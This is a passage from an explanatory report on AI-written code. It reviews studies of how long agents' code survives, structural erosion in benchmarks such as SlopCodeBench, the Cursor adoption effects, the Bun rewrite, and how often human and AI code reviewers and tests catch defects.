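Devin's code seems to last longer than human code in some rows and much shorter in others. The main reason for the difference is one pull request to pdfme, a project for making PDF files. It added 36,537 lines, 41.7% of all the Devin lines in the study, and developers changed only 4.8% of the lines it added. Without this pull request, the ratio in the first row rises from 0.90 to 1.42.

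Only two of the six ratios, 0.72 and 1.56, differ significantly from 1. The margins of error are wide because lines in the same project are not independent. One commit that reformats a file can change thousands of lines, which is closer to one event than to thousands. When the researchers ignored this dependence in the comparison across projects, 15 of their 22 analyses of Devin found that its code changed sooner. When they allowed for it, only three did, which is no more than chance would produce.

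The results also depend on how a study tracks lines. Some studies check whether the text at a given line number is still the same, so inserting a line at the top of a file makes everything below it seem to have changed. In a manual check, only about 36% of the changes reported by this method were real, compared with about 99% for a method that uses Git to follow lines as they move.

Rahman and colleagues ran 88 analyses, 44 for Devin and 44 for the other four agents combined. For the four agents, they found that AI-written code lasted longer than human code in 24 analyses, found no difference in 19, and found that it changed sooner in one. For Devin, they found that it lasted longer in one analysis, found no difference in 40, and found that it changed sooner in three. They also applied the designs of five other studies to their own data, and a single change in method altered each result.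 Different counting methods may therefore explain most of the disagreement between studies about how long AI-written code lasts.

Not every change is a repair. In one project, a commit restyled 128 lines of Devin's code to pass an automatic style check, and the basic method counts this as 128 changes. Among edits that altered a line's content, almost a fifth altered only the spacing. To see whether agents' code needed more bug fixes, Rahman and colleagues had three language models classify the commits that changed it and corrected the results for the models' errors. By majority vote, fixes made up 25% of the commits that changed the four agents' code, 26% of those that changed Devin's, and 23% of those that changed people's. These differences are well within the margin of error.

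People made 87.7% of the commits that changed code written by AI agents. Devin's changes to its own code usually came within days, and in most of the cases the researchers read, they continued the original work. People did most of the later maintenance, on code they had not written.

### Evidence of more follow-up changes

Mao and colleagues came to a different conclusion in March 2026, when they compared commits containing AI-written code with earlier human commits in the same projects. After seven days there was little difference. After 30 and 90 days, the files in the AI-assisted commits had received more changes, from more people, and had taken longer to stabilize. They were also slightly more likely to have received a commit that mentioned a fix. Most of the extra work was in a small share of the AI-assisted commits, which developers had to return to repeatedly.

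The finding is in some ways more striking because the AI-assisted commits were smaller, which left less new code to correct. It also fits the idea of latent defects, since the difference appeared only after the first week. In *Will It Survive?*, however, the gap grew in the opposite direction over the same months.

The two teams measured different things, which may partly explain the difference. Mao and colleagues counted later changes to a file, regardless of who wrote the changed lines. A frequently edited file will have many changes even if nobody touches the AI-written function in it. Rahman and colleagues tracked the added lines. When they counted whole files instead, they found no significant difference between agents and people, with a ratio of 0.97.

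The choice of human code probably matters more. To avoid code that people had secretly written with AI, Mao and colleagues took their human examples from before a project's first known use of AI. They also took them only from stable periods, when the project was neither growing nor shrinking much and developers had fewer reasons to return to any file. The AI-written code was not limited to stable periods and may often have arrived when the project was growing again, which would produce more follow-up changes even if the code were equally good. *Will It Survive?* used human pull requests from the first half of 2025, which makes the periods more similar but makes hidden AI use in the human group more likely.

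The tools also differed. Mao and colleagues studied mostly code that developers had copied from ChatGPT, while the agents in *Will It Survive?* could read the project before writing code. Code from a chat window may need more adjustment later, so both results could be right. But the stable periods make the evidence for extra follow-up work the weaker of the two.

### Sound code or unread code

Even if AI-written code stays unchanged for longer, it may not be better. Developers leave code alone when it works, but also when nobody uses it, when its defects have not yet caused trouble, or when it is so hard to follow that they avoid changing it. The shop's order-label function would go unchanged for five and a half years and look like the most reliable code in the program.

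Where the code is also makes a difference. In *Will It Survive?*, 35.6% of the lines from Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code were in test files, which developers change less often, compared with 24.1% of human-written lines. Adjusting for this and for how busy each file had been raised the four agents' ratio from 0.76 to 0.81, which accounts for some of the difference but not most of it.

Rahman and colleagues examined the reasons for later changes for signs of hidden defects. They argue that if agents' code survived only because its defects took longer to appear, bug fixes should make up a larger share of its later changes. The share was only slightly larger, 35.6% against 32.5%, and the difference was too small to be reliable. The check is sensible, but it can detect only defects found by the end of 2025, when the code was between five months and a year old. Because of this right-censoring,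 a fault that takes five years to appear would not show up in either group.

A better test would randomly sample unchanged lines written by agents and by people, and have reviewers check them for defects without knowing who wrote them. None of these studies did that. Without such a test, studies can interpret the same unchanged line in opposite ways. For example, the web request that Devin wrote without a time limit had gone unrepaired since December 2024. Liu and colleagues count it as a security issue that survived, while the method of *Will It Survive?* would count it as a line that nobody needed to change.

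## Is AI-written code harder to maintain?

In the first randomised experiment on this question, developers who took over code written with AI help changed it about as quickly as those who took over code written without it. But each developer made only one change to a small program. When agents extend their own code many times, its structure usually gets worse, and open-source projects that adopted the AI tool Cursor ended up with more complex code. How much this slows later work is still uncertain.

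### One change by a new developer

*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) reports a two-phase experiment with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. In the first phase, participants added a feature to RecipeFinder, a Java web application. They produced 39 working solutions with AI assistants and 37 without. In the second phase, 75 other developers, randomly assigned to the AI-assisted or unassisted solutions, each extended one without AI.

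The median time for the second change was 136 minutes on code written with AI and 173 minutes on code written without it. The 37-minute difference could easily be due to chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower. The quality of the finished code didn't differ significantly either. Borg and colleagues measured it with CodeHealth, a score from 1 to 10 that penalises code smells and was developed by Borg's employer, CodeScene. The AI users in the first phase had finished about 31% sooner, and there was no sign that this made extra work for the next person.

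Borg and colleagues planned for 128 people in the experiment's second phase but had 75, which gave them only a 57% chance of detecting a medium-sized difference. The times were also imprecise, because about half of all participants took breaks and many of those later estimated their hours from memory. An extra half hour per change would still fit the data, and over 50 changes that would add up to 25 hours.

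The task was also small, and several participants called it too simple. Participants worked in late 2024, mostly with GitHub Copilot, ChatGPT and Cursor, and none handed the whole task to an autonomous agent. The result therefore applies to code that a developer wrote with an AI assistant, which is now only one of the ways people use AI.

An average quality score can hide how much code there is to maintain. One participant let the AI do as much as possible and added 10,788 lines, while the median AI user added 123. About 90% of those lines were comments, tests and a large styling library, which also have to be maintained. The solution had one of the highest CodeHealth scores in the first phase, because the score averages over the code and does not penalise its quantity.

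### Agents that build on their own code

Maintenance usually means many changes, each made on top of the last. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests how agents cope with this. The benchmark has 36 programming problems, divided into 196 checkpoints. At each problem's first checkpoint, the agent writes a program from scratch. At each later checkpoint, it gets new requirements and must extend its own code without any record of the earlier conversation.

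One problem asks for a program that searches source code, at first only in Python files. The second checkpoint adds JavaScript and C++, the third adds searches by code structure, the fourth adds automatic corrections, and the fifth adds three more languages. An agent that scatters Python-specific code through the first version has to rework it at the second and fifth checkpoints. The requirements never specify how to organise the program, so the agent chooses the structure itself and has to build on it at later checkpoints.

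No agent completed a whole problem without failing a test. The best, GPT 5.5, passed every test at 14.8% of the checkpoints. This standard is strict because each checkpoint repeats earlier tests, so one early mistake can make the code fail every later checkpoint. GPT 5.5 passed the tests of the main new functions at 66.8% of checkpoints.

Orlanski and colleagues also measured what they call structural erosion, the degree to which a program's complexity is concentrated in a few complicated functions. They use cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent paths through a function. A function with no branches has a complexity of 1, and each `if` or loop adds at least 1. They then give each function a "mass":

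```text
mass    = complexity × √(lines of code)
erosion = mass of functions with complexity above 10 ÷ mass of all functions
```

Suppose a program has one large function and nine small ones. Each small function has 16 lines and a complexity of 3, and doesn't change. The large function starts with 100 lines and a complexity of 12. An agent then adds several features to it, and it grows to 144 lines and a complexity of 20.

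| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mass of the large function | 12 × √100 = 120 | 20 × √144 = 240 |
| Mass of the nine small functions | 9 × 3 × √16 = 108 | 108 |
| Erosion | 120 ÷ 228 = 0.53 | 240 ÷ 348 = 0.69 |

Because of the cut-off at 10, a small change in complexity can cause a large change in the measure. If the large function had started with a complexity of 10, erosion would have been 0. An agent could also reduce the later version's erosion to 0 by splitting the large function into three functions of complexity 7 or 8, whether or not the pieces made sense on their own.

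Erosion rose in 77% of the runs. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a command-line program whose main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints, while its complexity rose from 13 to 92. The first version used a standard Python library to read the user's options. The last version read them with a hand-written loop that had two nearly identical branches for each of seven options, so anyone who fixes a mistake in one branch has to check the other thirteen.

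The second measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that are duplicates or match one of 137 wasteful patterns. It rose in 75.5% of the runs, almost entirely because of duplication.

### Does erosion make later changes harder?

Orlanski and colleagues found little sign that high erosion hurt the agents. Erosion at one checkpoint had almost no correlation with the share of tests passed at the next (−0.018, where 1 or −1 would be a perfect relationship) and only a weak correlation with the next checkpoint's cost (0.167). The number of lines in the program predicted both better, with correlations of −0.212 for tests passed and 0.502 for cost. For an agent, then, the main burden seems to be the amount of code, however it is organized.

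Eroded code may affect people and agents differently. A function with 92 paths is hard for a person to keep in mind, while an agent can reread it in seconds. SlopCodeBench had no human maintainers, so it doesn't show how much harder the eroded programs would be for people to maintain.

For comparison, Orlanski and colleagues measured 473 Python projects on GitHub. These had an average erosion of 0.34, against 0.68 for the agents' code, and an average verbosity of 0.19, against 0.44. Erosion had risen over time in 53% of the human projects where the researchers could compare it, and verbosity in 68%. Human code also decays, but less often and more slowly than the agents' code.

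This comparison is not entirely fair because the human projects did different work, and many had been reviewed and cleaned up over years, while the agents' programs were new. A better control would have people work through the same 36 problems. The basic instructions also discouraged cleanup by telling the agent to write a program that met the specification and adding, "That is all you need to do."

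Orlanski and colleagues tried two other sets of instructions. One, called anti-slop, told the agent to avoid things like oversized functions, deep nesting and trivial wrappers. The other required a plan before any coding. The results for anti-slop were:

| Model | Erosion: basic → anti-slop | Checkpoints fully passed: basic → anti-slop |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.3 Codex | 0.64 → 0.42 | 11.2% → 11.2% |
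| GPT 5.4 | 0.51 → 0.28 | 10.7% → 9.2% |
| GPT 5.5 | 0.49 → 0.21 | 14.8% → 9.2% |

The researchers emphasise that the agents started from a better position, but their code still got worse from checkpoint to checkpoint at about the same rate, except for GPT 5.4 under the anti-slop instructions. The two sets of instructions also raised costs by 12% on average, and GPT 5.5 got fewer checkpoints fully right. But a short list of instructions brought the average erosion of two models below that of the human projects. Part of this must be because the instructions named the patterns that the researchers measured, so it is less certain that the code became easier to work with.

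The newest models in the study are GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced. GPT 5.5 led the public leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, in June 2026. Under the basic instructions, erosion fell from 0.73 with GPT 5.2 Codex to 0.49 with GPT 5.5, but rose from 0.70 with Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.76 with Opus 4.7. Better models do not necessarily write better-organised code, although OpenAI's results suggest that they can.

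### What happened in projects that adopted AI

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) studied real projects instead of test problems. It matched 806 GitHub projects that had added a settings file for Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, with 1,380 similar projects that had not, and compared how the two groups changed. Most of the 806 added the file between August 2024 and March 2025.

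The method, difference-in-differences, removes the change that would have happened anyway. Suppose static-analysis warnings rise from 100 to 143 in the projects with Cursor and from 100 to 110 in the others over the same months. The estimated effect of Cursor is then a 30% increase (143 ÷ 110 = 1.3). The estimate is valid only if both groups would have changed in the same way without Cursor. They did so in the months before adoption, which supports the assumption but can't prove it.

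In the first month after adoption, developers added three to five times as many lines as expected, but the gain was gone after two months. Warnings stayed 30% higher on average, and the total complexity of the code stayed 42% higher. Duplication did not change significantly.

Most of this reflects the larger amount of code. If a program grows from 10,000 lines to 14,000 and keeps the same rate of five warnings per thousand lines, its warnings rise from 50 to 70. When He and colleagues adjusted for project size in a second analysis, Cursor had no measurable effect on warnings, but complexity was still about 9% higher. The 9% figure is a better estimate of how AI changed the code itself, while the larger figures are closer to the total a team would face.

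He and colleagues also found that projects with more warnings and complexity added less code in the following month, as the idea of technical debt predicts. But this explains little of the lost speed. They estimate that complexity would have to rise about threefold, or warnings about fivefold, to cancel the whole gain from Cursor. They think it more likely that many developers tried Cursor, became frustrated and used it less. Projects remained faster in the months when developers were still editing their Cursor settings.

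The typical project in this group had only three contributors. In *GenAI's Hidden Cost*, Niemeyer and Wessel (2026) compared trends in 1,091 open-source Python projects before and after generative AI came into wide use, and found that the changes differed by project size. In small and medium projects, code debt (problems within individual pieces of code) began to grow faster. In large projects, code debt stayed stable and architectural debt (problems in the structure of the whole system) fell faster than before, but design debt (problems in how the code is divided into parts) increased.

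Large projects may have stricter review, or may use AI to reorganise old code that nobody had time to work on. A comparison of trends can't show whether either explanation is right, and other changes in the same period could have contributed. Such a comparison is weaker evidence than the Cursor study, which compared adopters with similar projects in the same months.

The choice of measure is another reason for the conflicting results. *Faster Code, Deeper Debt?* (Ehsani, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 104 sources on technical debt from AI-assisted coding and found no standard benchmark and no measure designed for it. It also cites earlier research in which tools for detecting debt differed in what they counted as debt. One of its sources, a report by the company GitClear on 211 million lines of code from 2020 to 2024, found a rise in duplication that the Cursor study did not find.

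Even so, the main findings can all be true at once. Borg and colleagues measured how long a person takes to make one change, while the others measured the shape and quantity of code after many changes. A given piece of AI-written code may take no longer to change, but a developer may still have a harder job after two years because there is so much more code. There is strong evidence that AI use leads to more code, but much weaker evidence that each thousand lines is harder to maintain. The Cursor study suggests that this second effect was modest for tools of its time.

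### Cognitive debt

These studies all examine the code, but maintenance also depends on what the maintainers know. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (Storey, 2026) argues that AI now generates code faster than teams can understand it. Storey, a computer science professor at the University of Victoria in Canada, calls the loss of shared understanding cognitive debt. She writes that the people responsible for the code "may have simply lost the plot" even where the code could be easy to understand (quoted in Willison, 2026).

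In the shop from the first section, a developer who writes the label function by hand has at least thought about how labels work. A year later, when the owner wants to merge two shops' orders, she may remember that the function depends on the highest label. If an agent wrote the function and she approved it after a glance, she has to work out this dependency first, or may not realise it exists. As Storey (2026) points out in an earlier essay, this kind of debt doesn't usually show up in failed builds. The team notices it only when it needs to change something.

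Storey's own evidence is mostly experience. Her essay describes a student team that she coached. 

In the newsletter article *Cognitive debt*, Storey reports that many practitioners who read her essays recognised the problem. People who respond to an essay are the most likely to agree with it, so their responses show that the problem exists in some teams but not how common it is.

*Echoes of AI* can't settle whether AI-written code causes cognitive debt, although its results may seem to count against the idea. Everyone in the study's second phase was new to the code, so neither group had any understanding to lose. A test for cognitive debt would compare developers returning after six months to code they wrote by hand with developers returning to code they accepted from an AI. Borg and colleagues name cognitive debt as a risk to study in future research.

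Linux kernel bugs lasted longer when someone other than their author fixed them, which is weak, indirect evidence for Storey's claim. The claim is plausible and fits what programmers have long known about taking over a departed colleague's work, but the size of the effect is unknown.

AI could also reduce the problem. In a follow-up, Storey (2026) suggests teams could use it to make their understanding more visible, for example by recording what a program is meant to do. An agent can also explain unfamiliar code, but it can only infer the original purpose from what is in the project. If nobody recorded why the shop wanted five-digit labels, the agent's explanation of them will be a guess.

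### Can cheap rewriting cancel the debt?

Technical debt may no longer matter much if an agent can rewrite a bad program in days instead of months, because a team could let the debt grow and then remove it all in one rewrite.

The best-documented case is Bun, a program for running and packaging JavaScript. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes moving its 535,496 lines from the language Zig to Rust in 11 days, using up to 64 copies of Claude at a time. At list prices, the model use would have cost about $165,000, or 31 cents per original line. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, so he has an interest in the result, but he also reports the failures in detail.

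The rewrite was meant to remove memory-management bugs. Bun's programmers had to release memory by hand, and sometimes forgot or did it twice, which caused leaks and crashes. Rust does much of this automatically, and its compiler rejects many of the remaining mistakes. The new version fixed 128 bugs that Sumner's team could reproduce in the old one. In one test, building the same project 2,000 times used 6,745 megabytes of memory before the rewrite and 609 afterwards.

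The rewrite also introduced 19 known regressions, things that had worked before and then broke. One came from a line that checked a result and added a file to a list. In Zig, the whole line ran in every version of the program. The Rust equivalent runs only in the version developers use for debugging, so the released version never added the file, and a feature that refreshes web pages during editing sometimes failed.

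Another regression exposed an old latent defect. Bun keeps long file names in a list made of blocks, and Claude had left a temporary block size of 64 instead of the original 2,048. This lowered the limit from 8.4 million names to 270,272, which some real projects reached. Claude had also copied an off-by-one error from the Zig code that occurred only near the limit, which hardly anyone would have reached in the original. The Rust version stopped the program when this happened, while the old version on Mac and Linux would have written past the end of the list.

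Sumner's team has fixed all 19, but two AI reviewers for every change and a test suite that makes more than a million checks had missed them. Passing the tests therefore did not mean that the two versions behaved alike. The suite also made the project possible. It is written in TypeScript, which is neither the old version's language nor the new one's, so it could test the new version without any changes. Many old company programs have no comparable test suite, and those with the most technical debt are probably the least likely to have one.

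Sumner deliberately left most of the structural debt in place when rewriting Bun in Rust. He had Claude translate the Zig code file by file and keep the architecture, so that anyone who knew the old version would recognise the new one. A fresh design could have removed more debt, but the team would have had to learn it from scratch.

A fresh design can also lose things that nobody wrote down. Modern Descartes' *What's in a codebase?* (2026) argues that the existing code is the most faithful specification of a product, because it is what users and engineers deal with every day. Forrester's *When The Agents Take The Keyboard*, about Cloudflare's rewrite of the popular website-building tool Next.js, says that rewrites usually throw away years of hidden bug fixes and security patches. According to sysdesign-wiki's *AI-assisted codebase rewrite*, one engineer completed the Cloudflare rewrite in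 about a week for $1,100, and it covered 94% of Next.js's programming interface. Next.js was well suited to a rewrite because it has a well-specified interface, which most internal company software lacks.

The order-label function shows both risks. Rust compares text the same way Python does, so a faithful translation would compile, pass the old tests and still fail after the shop's 100,000th order. A fresh design might number the orders properly but leave out the nightly script that renames duplicates, because it looks pointless to anyone who doesn't know why it is there. Neither rewrite would change the labels already printed on parcels, stored in the accounts and copied into the warehouse's system.

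## What can code review catch?

In experiments, between 35% and 97% of reviewers missed a planted vulnerability when nobody had told them to look for security problems. Simply telling them to look helped a great deal. AI reviewers have improved quickly, and the best one in an October 2026 benchmark found 64% of the bugs that developers in public projects had noticed only after merging. But AI reviewers do worse when the problem isn't visible in the changed lines.

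### What the changed lines show

A reviewer usually starts from the author's description and a diff, which shows the lines a change adds or removes and a few lines around them. If the shop's agent submits its function for return labels, the diff contains a short, tidy function that looks just like `next_order` with a different prefix. A reviewer with twenty other changes waiting could approve it in a minute.

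Several kinds of defect are hard to see in a diff. Missing code doesn't appear there, which helps explain why a second developer accepted the Heartbleed change. A problem may also depend on a file that the change doesn't touch. If the shop's refund page assumes that every label begins with "ORD", the new labels will break it, but a reviewer won't see that page in the diff. Other defects appear only in cases a reviewer is unlikely to imagine, such as the function's failure at the 100,000th return.

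Reviewers can open other files, but they need a reason to, and many bugs are not visible in the diff. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) collected bugs that developers had confirmed and fixed, and traced each one to the pull request that contained it. In 98 public projects, 46.1% of the bugs were visible in the diff. In two very large private repositories at one company, only 22.8% were. Finding the rest required knowing the project, reading other files or running the program.

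Review also relies on the honesty of whoever approves the changes, and at XZ the attacker was a trusted maintainer.

### Experiments with planted vulnerabilities

Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, asked 146 people to review about 140 lines of Java for managing employees' holidays. Most were professional developers, and the instructions didn't mention security. One version of the code permitted SQL injection, and the other accepted negative numbers, which a user could exploit. After the first review, the researchers warned everyone that the code contained a vulnerability and let those who had missed it look again.

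A year later, in *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) gave 150 people 160 lines of code for registering users on a website. The code had two vulnerabilities. It logged the user's e-mail address and unencrypted password when a database error occurred, and it protected stored passwords with MD5, an old method that attackers can break. This time, the researchers told some participants, but not others, beforehand to look for security problems.

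| Planted vulnerability | Found without a prompt | Found with a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| SQL injection (2021) | 52 of 80 (65%) | 65 of 80 (81%) |
| Negative number accepted (2021) | 14 of 66 (21%) | 21 of 66 (32%) |
| Password written to a log (2022) | 1 of 33 (3%) | 19 of 41 (46%) |
| MD5 (2022) | 7 of 33 (21%) | 25 of 41 (61%) |

The 2021 figures in the last column include people who had already found the vulnerability before the warning.

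Two other groups in the 2022 experiment got a security checklist along with the instruction. The checklists made no significant difference, even when the list had only seven items, all relevant to the code under review. Counting both vulnerabilities together, the unprompted reviewers found 12% and the three prompted groups found 54%, about four and a half times as many. Braz and colleagues report that prompted reviewers were eight times more likely to find a vulnerability, but that figure is a ratio of odds.

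Unprompted reviewers who missed a vulnerability often said they were focusing on something else, such as the code's structure, or didn't know enough about security. One had assumed there would be "some separate security assessment". Reviewers also missed ordinary bugs. Only 76 of the 146 reviewers found a bug in the 2021 code that was unrelated to security and occurred in a rare case.

The volunteers were reading unfamiliar code with nothing at stake, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. On the other hand, the code was short and self-contained, and they knew that researchers would examine their reviews. The benefit of a prompt may be smaller in practice, because a reminder that appears on every pull request is easy to ignore. Familiarity with the type of defect also mattered a lot. Many developers recognise SQL injection on sight, but the negative number, like the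 shop's order-label fault, doesn't follow a well-known pattern.

### Flagged changes that projects merged

Reviewers might be expected to take extra care with changes that concern security. Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues (2026), in *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, searched 33,596 pull requests by coding agents and identified 675 of this kind. They ran the static analyser Semgrep on each project with and without the change, and counted only alerts that the change had added. There was at least one new alert in 104 of the pull requests (15.4%). The percentages they give for each agent yield these totals:

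| Outcome | Pull requests | With a new alert |
|---|---|---|
| Merged | 354 | 51 (14.4%) |
| Rejected | 219 | 29 (13.2%) |
| Still open | 102 | 24 (23.5%) |

Semgrep alerts were slightly less common among rejected changes than among accepted ones, which suggests that maintainers were not screening out the weaknesses Semgrep detects. Maintainers did reject the change with the most alerts, 109. However, they gave no reason for 38.8% of the rejections, and another 12.3% were for prolonged inactivity.

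The study shows that the maintainers' decisions had little to do with what a scanner would have reported. The alerts don't prove that 51 merged changes were vulnerable or that the others were safe. More than a third of the alerts concerned text-matching patterns that can be very slow on certain input, which is harmless if no attacker can supply that input. The study also had no human-written changes for comparison.

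Some pull requests may get no review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) reports that 61% of 33,596 agent pull requests from the same database had no recorded review.

### How people review agents' work

Despite that 61%, people seem to review agents' pull requests about as often as human ones. In projects that had both kinds, 71% of the agents' pull requests had a recorded review, against 65% of the human ones, but many of these reviews came only from AI tools. Duma and colleagues' counts imply that a person took part in reviewing about 30% of the agents' pull requests and 31% of the human ones.

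The bigger difference was in how people took part. People reviewed 8% of the reviewed agent pull requests without any AI tool, compared with 25% of the human ones. About a quarter of people's comments on agents' work were instructions to an AI tool, for example to fix a formatting error, compared with under 2% on human work. The review records don't show how carefully, if at all, the developer who gave the agent its task read the code before opening the pull request.

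Some evidence suggests that agents' work takes more effort to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-generated code went through 11.8% more rounds than human-written code. The extra rounds could reflect greater care or worse code. Either way, they take time from reviewers, who already had a backlog in the study of 718 firms described in the first section. Long changes make review harder still, and Yang and colleagues cite earlier research in which a smaller share of human reviewers' comments were useful when the change was larger.

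Fluent writing may also make people less careful. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) warns that clear explanations and well-structured code can make an answer look more reliable than it is. The best-known evidence of overconfidence is from the early days of AI assistants. *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) found that people with an assistant wrote significantly less secure code than people without one, and were more likely to believe their code was secure. Today's tools are very different, and the participants were writing code rather than reviewing someone else's.

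A more recent experiment suggests that developers are now warier, at least when they are told that AI wrote the code. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 practitioners as they reviewed four short Python files. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as the work of a fictional AI tool, with each passage labelled for only some participants. Participants looked at labelled code for longer, by up to 60% when it was complex. The length of their eye movements hardly changed, which the researchers interpret as equally thorough reading.

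The label may have attracted attention simply because it came with highlighting and extra text. Khojah and colleagues also didn't measure how many of the planted faults people found, so it's unclear whether the extra time helped. Where agents write most of the code, nearly all of it would carry the label, so the label couldn't direct attention to any particular part.

### How many bugs AI reviewers find

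Yang and colleagues built their collection of bugs to test AI reviewers. The public part has 1,000 pull requests, each with one known bug. In half of them, a human reviewer had caught the bug before merging. In the other half, developers had found it only afterwards. The AI reviewer could explore the whole project but didn't know that there was a bug. This table shows how often one of its top five comments identified it:

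| AI reviewer | Bugs people caught in review | Bugs people found after merging |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.1% | 36.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.6% | 49.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% |

The last column matters most for latent defects, because these bugs had already entered the project. Opus 5 would have caught nearly two thirds of them at an average of about $3 per review. It came out about five months after Opus 4.6, and stronger models have come out since.

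The results may still be too optimistic for defects like Heartbleed. The researchers used SZZ to trace the bugs found after merging, so bugs whose fix only adds a missing check are probably underrepresented. Performance was also up to 25.5% lower in the company's private repositories. Fewer bugs were visible in the diff there, but that explains only about a fifth of the gap. Models may also have done better on the public projects because they had seen some of them, including the later fixes, in training.

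AI reviewers usually found the right file but often failed to identify the bug in it. Across the six strongest models, the reviewer opened the file with the bug in 95.6% of runs, commented on that file in 80.2% and correctly identified the bug in 56.2%. AI reviewers mostly read and searched, and only 8% of their steps involved running code. They could also rely too heavily on descriptions of what the code did. In one change to Selenium, a tool for testing websites, every model approved a faulty condition because a code comment and the pull request description both described it as doing what the author intended.

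Other benchmarks give much lower figures. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested AI reviewers on 174 known defects in Python projects, and the best found about a third. The models were older, and most of the tests gave them less freedom to explore the project. Google's Gemini Code Assist found only 8.1% of the known defects, even though 78% of its comments were useful. A team that judges a tool by whether its comments seem sensible could therefore badly overestimate how many defects it catches.

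### False alarms

Yang and colleagues didn't check whether the AI reviewers' other comments were correct. Opus 5 made about six comments per pull request, so for each known bug it found, a developer would have had several other comments to assess. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports that models tend to flag correct code as faulty, and that asking them for explanations and proposed fixes can make this worse.

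*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured the harm that LLM code review can do. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each wrote solutions to 116 programming-contest problems. Each model then reviewed both sets of solutions without running them, and returned each program either unchanged or revised.

| Writer | Reviewer | Wrong programs repaired | Correct programs broken |
|---|---|---|---|
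| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 |

GPT-5.5's review made Claude's work worse overall, because it broke 13 correct programs and repaired only three. In a real project, tests or a developer might stop a bad correction. But an agent that acts on review comments automatically can introduce a new defect in response to a false alarm.

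### Do models miss their own mistakes?

If the same model writes and reviews the code, it may overlook the same problem twice. Even *The End of Code Review* (2026), which argues for replacing human reviewers with agents, acknowledges this risk and recommends using several models.

The experiment with contest problems suggests that the risk is real but limited. GPT-5.5 repaired 21 of its own 33 wrong programs, so it could find most of its mistakes on a second look. Claude repaired 26 of the same 33, but it was also the stronger programmer. Neither model could repair more than three of Claude's ten wrong programs, perhaps because those problems were hard. This fits the earlier experiment on copied memory errors, in which agents recognised most of their own bugs when asked.

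In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) compared pairs of reviews on 30 pieces of code and documentation with 150 planted errors. Two reviews by the model that had written the material found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by another company's model found 56.7%. But two reviews by the strongest outside model did about as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. The evidence is also weak because Song could not verify all the records of the same-model reviews. And since the errors were planted, the experiment provides little evidence about the mistakes a model makes on its own.

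Using another company's model doesn't guarantee an independent opinion either. Song cites a study by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 models. In one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, and more accurate models had more errors in common. This can happen in code review too. In the Selenium case, the same description misled models from two companies. If the shop's owner asks for five-digit labels, every model that checks the code against that request will find that the code meets it.

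### Design and intent

People were better than AI reviewers at catching maintainability problems in Yang and colleagues' data, but worse at catching severe bugs. That fits how developers normally use review. Khojah and colleagues cite research in which only 15% of the changes prompted by reviews altered how the program worked, while the rest concerned matters such as its structure and documentation. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) took its test cases from issues that human reviewers had raised, and the AI reviewers identified only about 40% of them.

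Some of these judgements depend on what the project is for. In about a sixth of the rejections that Rabbi and colleagues studied, maintainers objected that the design was poor, the change added nothing useful or somebody had already solved the problem. Code can pass every test and still deserve rejection for these reasons. In the shop example, a reviewer who knows that sales are doubling every year might ask why the labels have only five digits, even if they haven't noticed how Python compares text.

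Review also spreads knowledge of the code within a team, which helps prevent the cognitive debt described in the previous section. A person still has to read the change for this to happen, even if an AI tool has already checked it for bugs.

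## What can tests catch?

A test can miss a fault because its inputs don't trigger it or because its expected result is wrong. When researchers strengthened the tests of a popular coding benchmark in 2026, a fifth of the AI-written fixes that had passed the old tests failed the new ones. When models write tests for faulty code, they often take the expected result from that code, so the tests can pass despite the fault.

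### The arithmetic of rare triggers

The tests for the shop's `next_order` function used lists of 0, 1, 417 and 12,000 orders. They show that the function works for those four lists, but not that it works for any others. It works for lists of up to 99,999 orders and fails on longer ones.

Trying more inputs helps less than one might expect. Suppose one input in a billion triggers a fault, and a tester picks inputs at random. The chance that a million tests trigger the fault at least once is

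1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.001

or about 0.1%. A billion tests would raise the chance to 63%, and it would take about three billion to reach 95%. At a thousand tests a second, that is 35 days of testing. Users can get there sooner because there are so many of them. If a million people each use the program 100 times a day, it handles a billion inputs every ten days and fails about once in that time.

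The calculation also assumes that testers draw their inputs from the same range as users. A script that tests `next_order` with random order counts up to 50,000 will never find the fault. If the counts go up to 200,000, about half of the tests trigger it. A tester who thinks to check what happens after 99,999 can find it with a single test.

### A line that ran five million times

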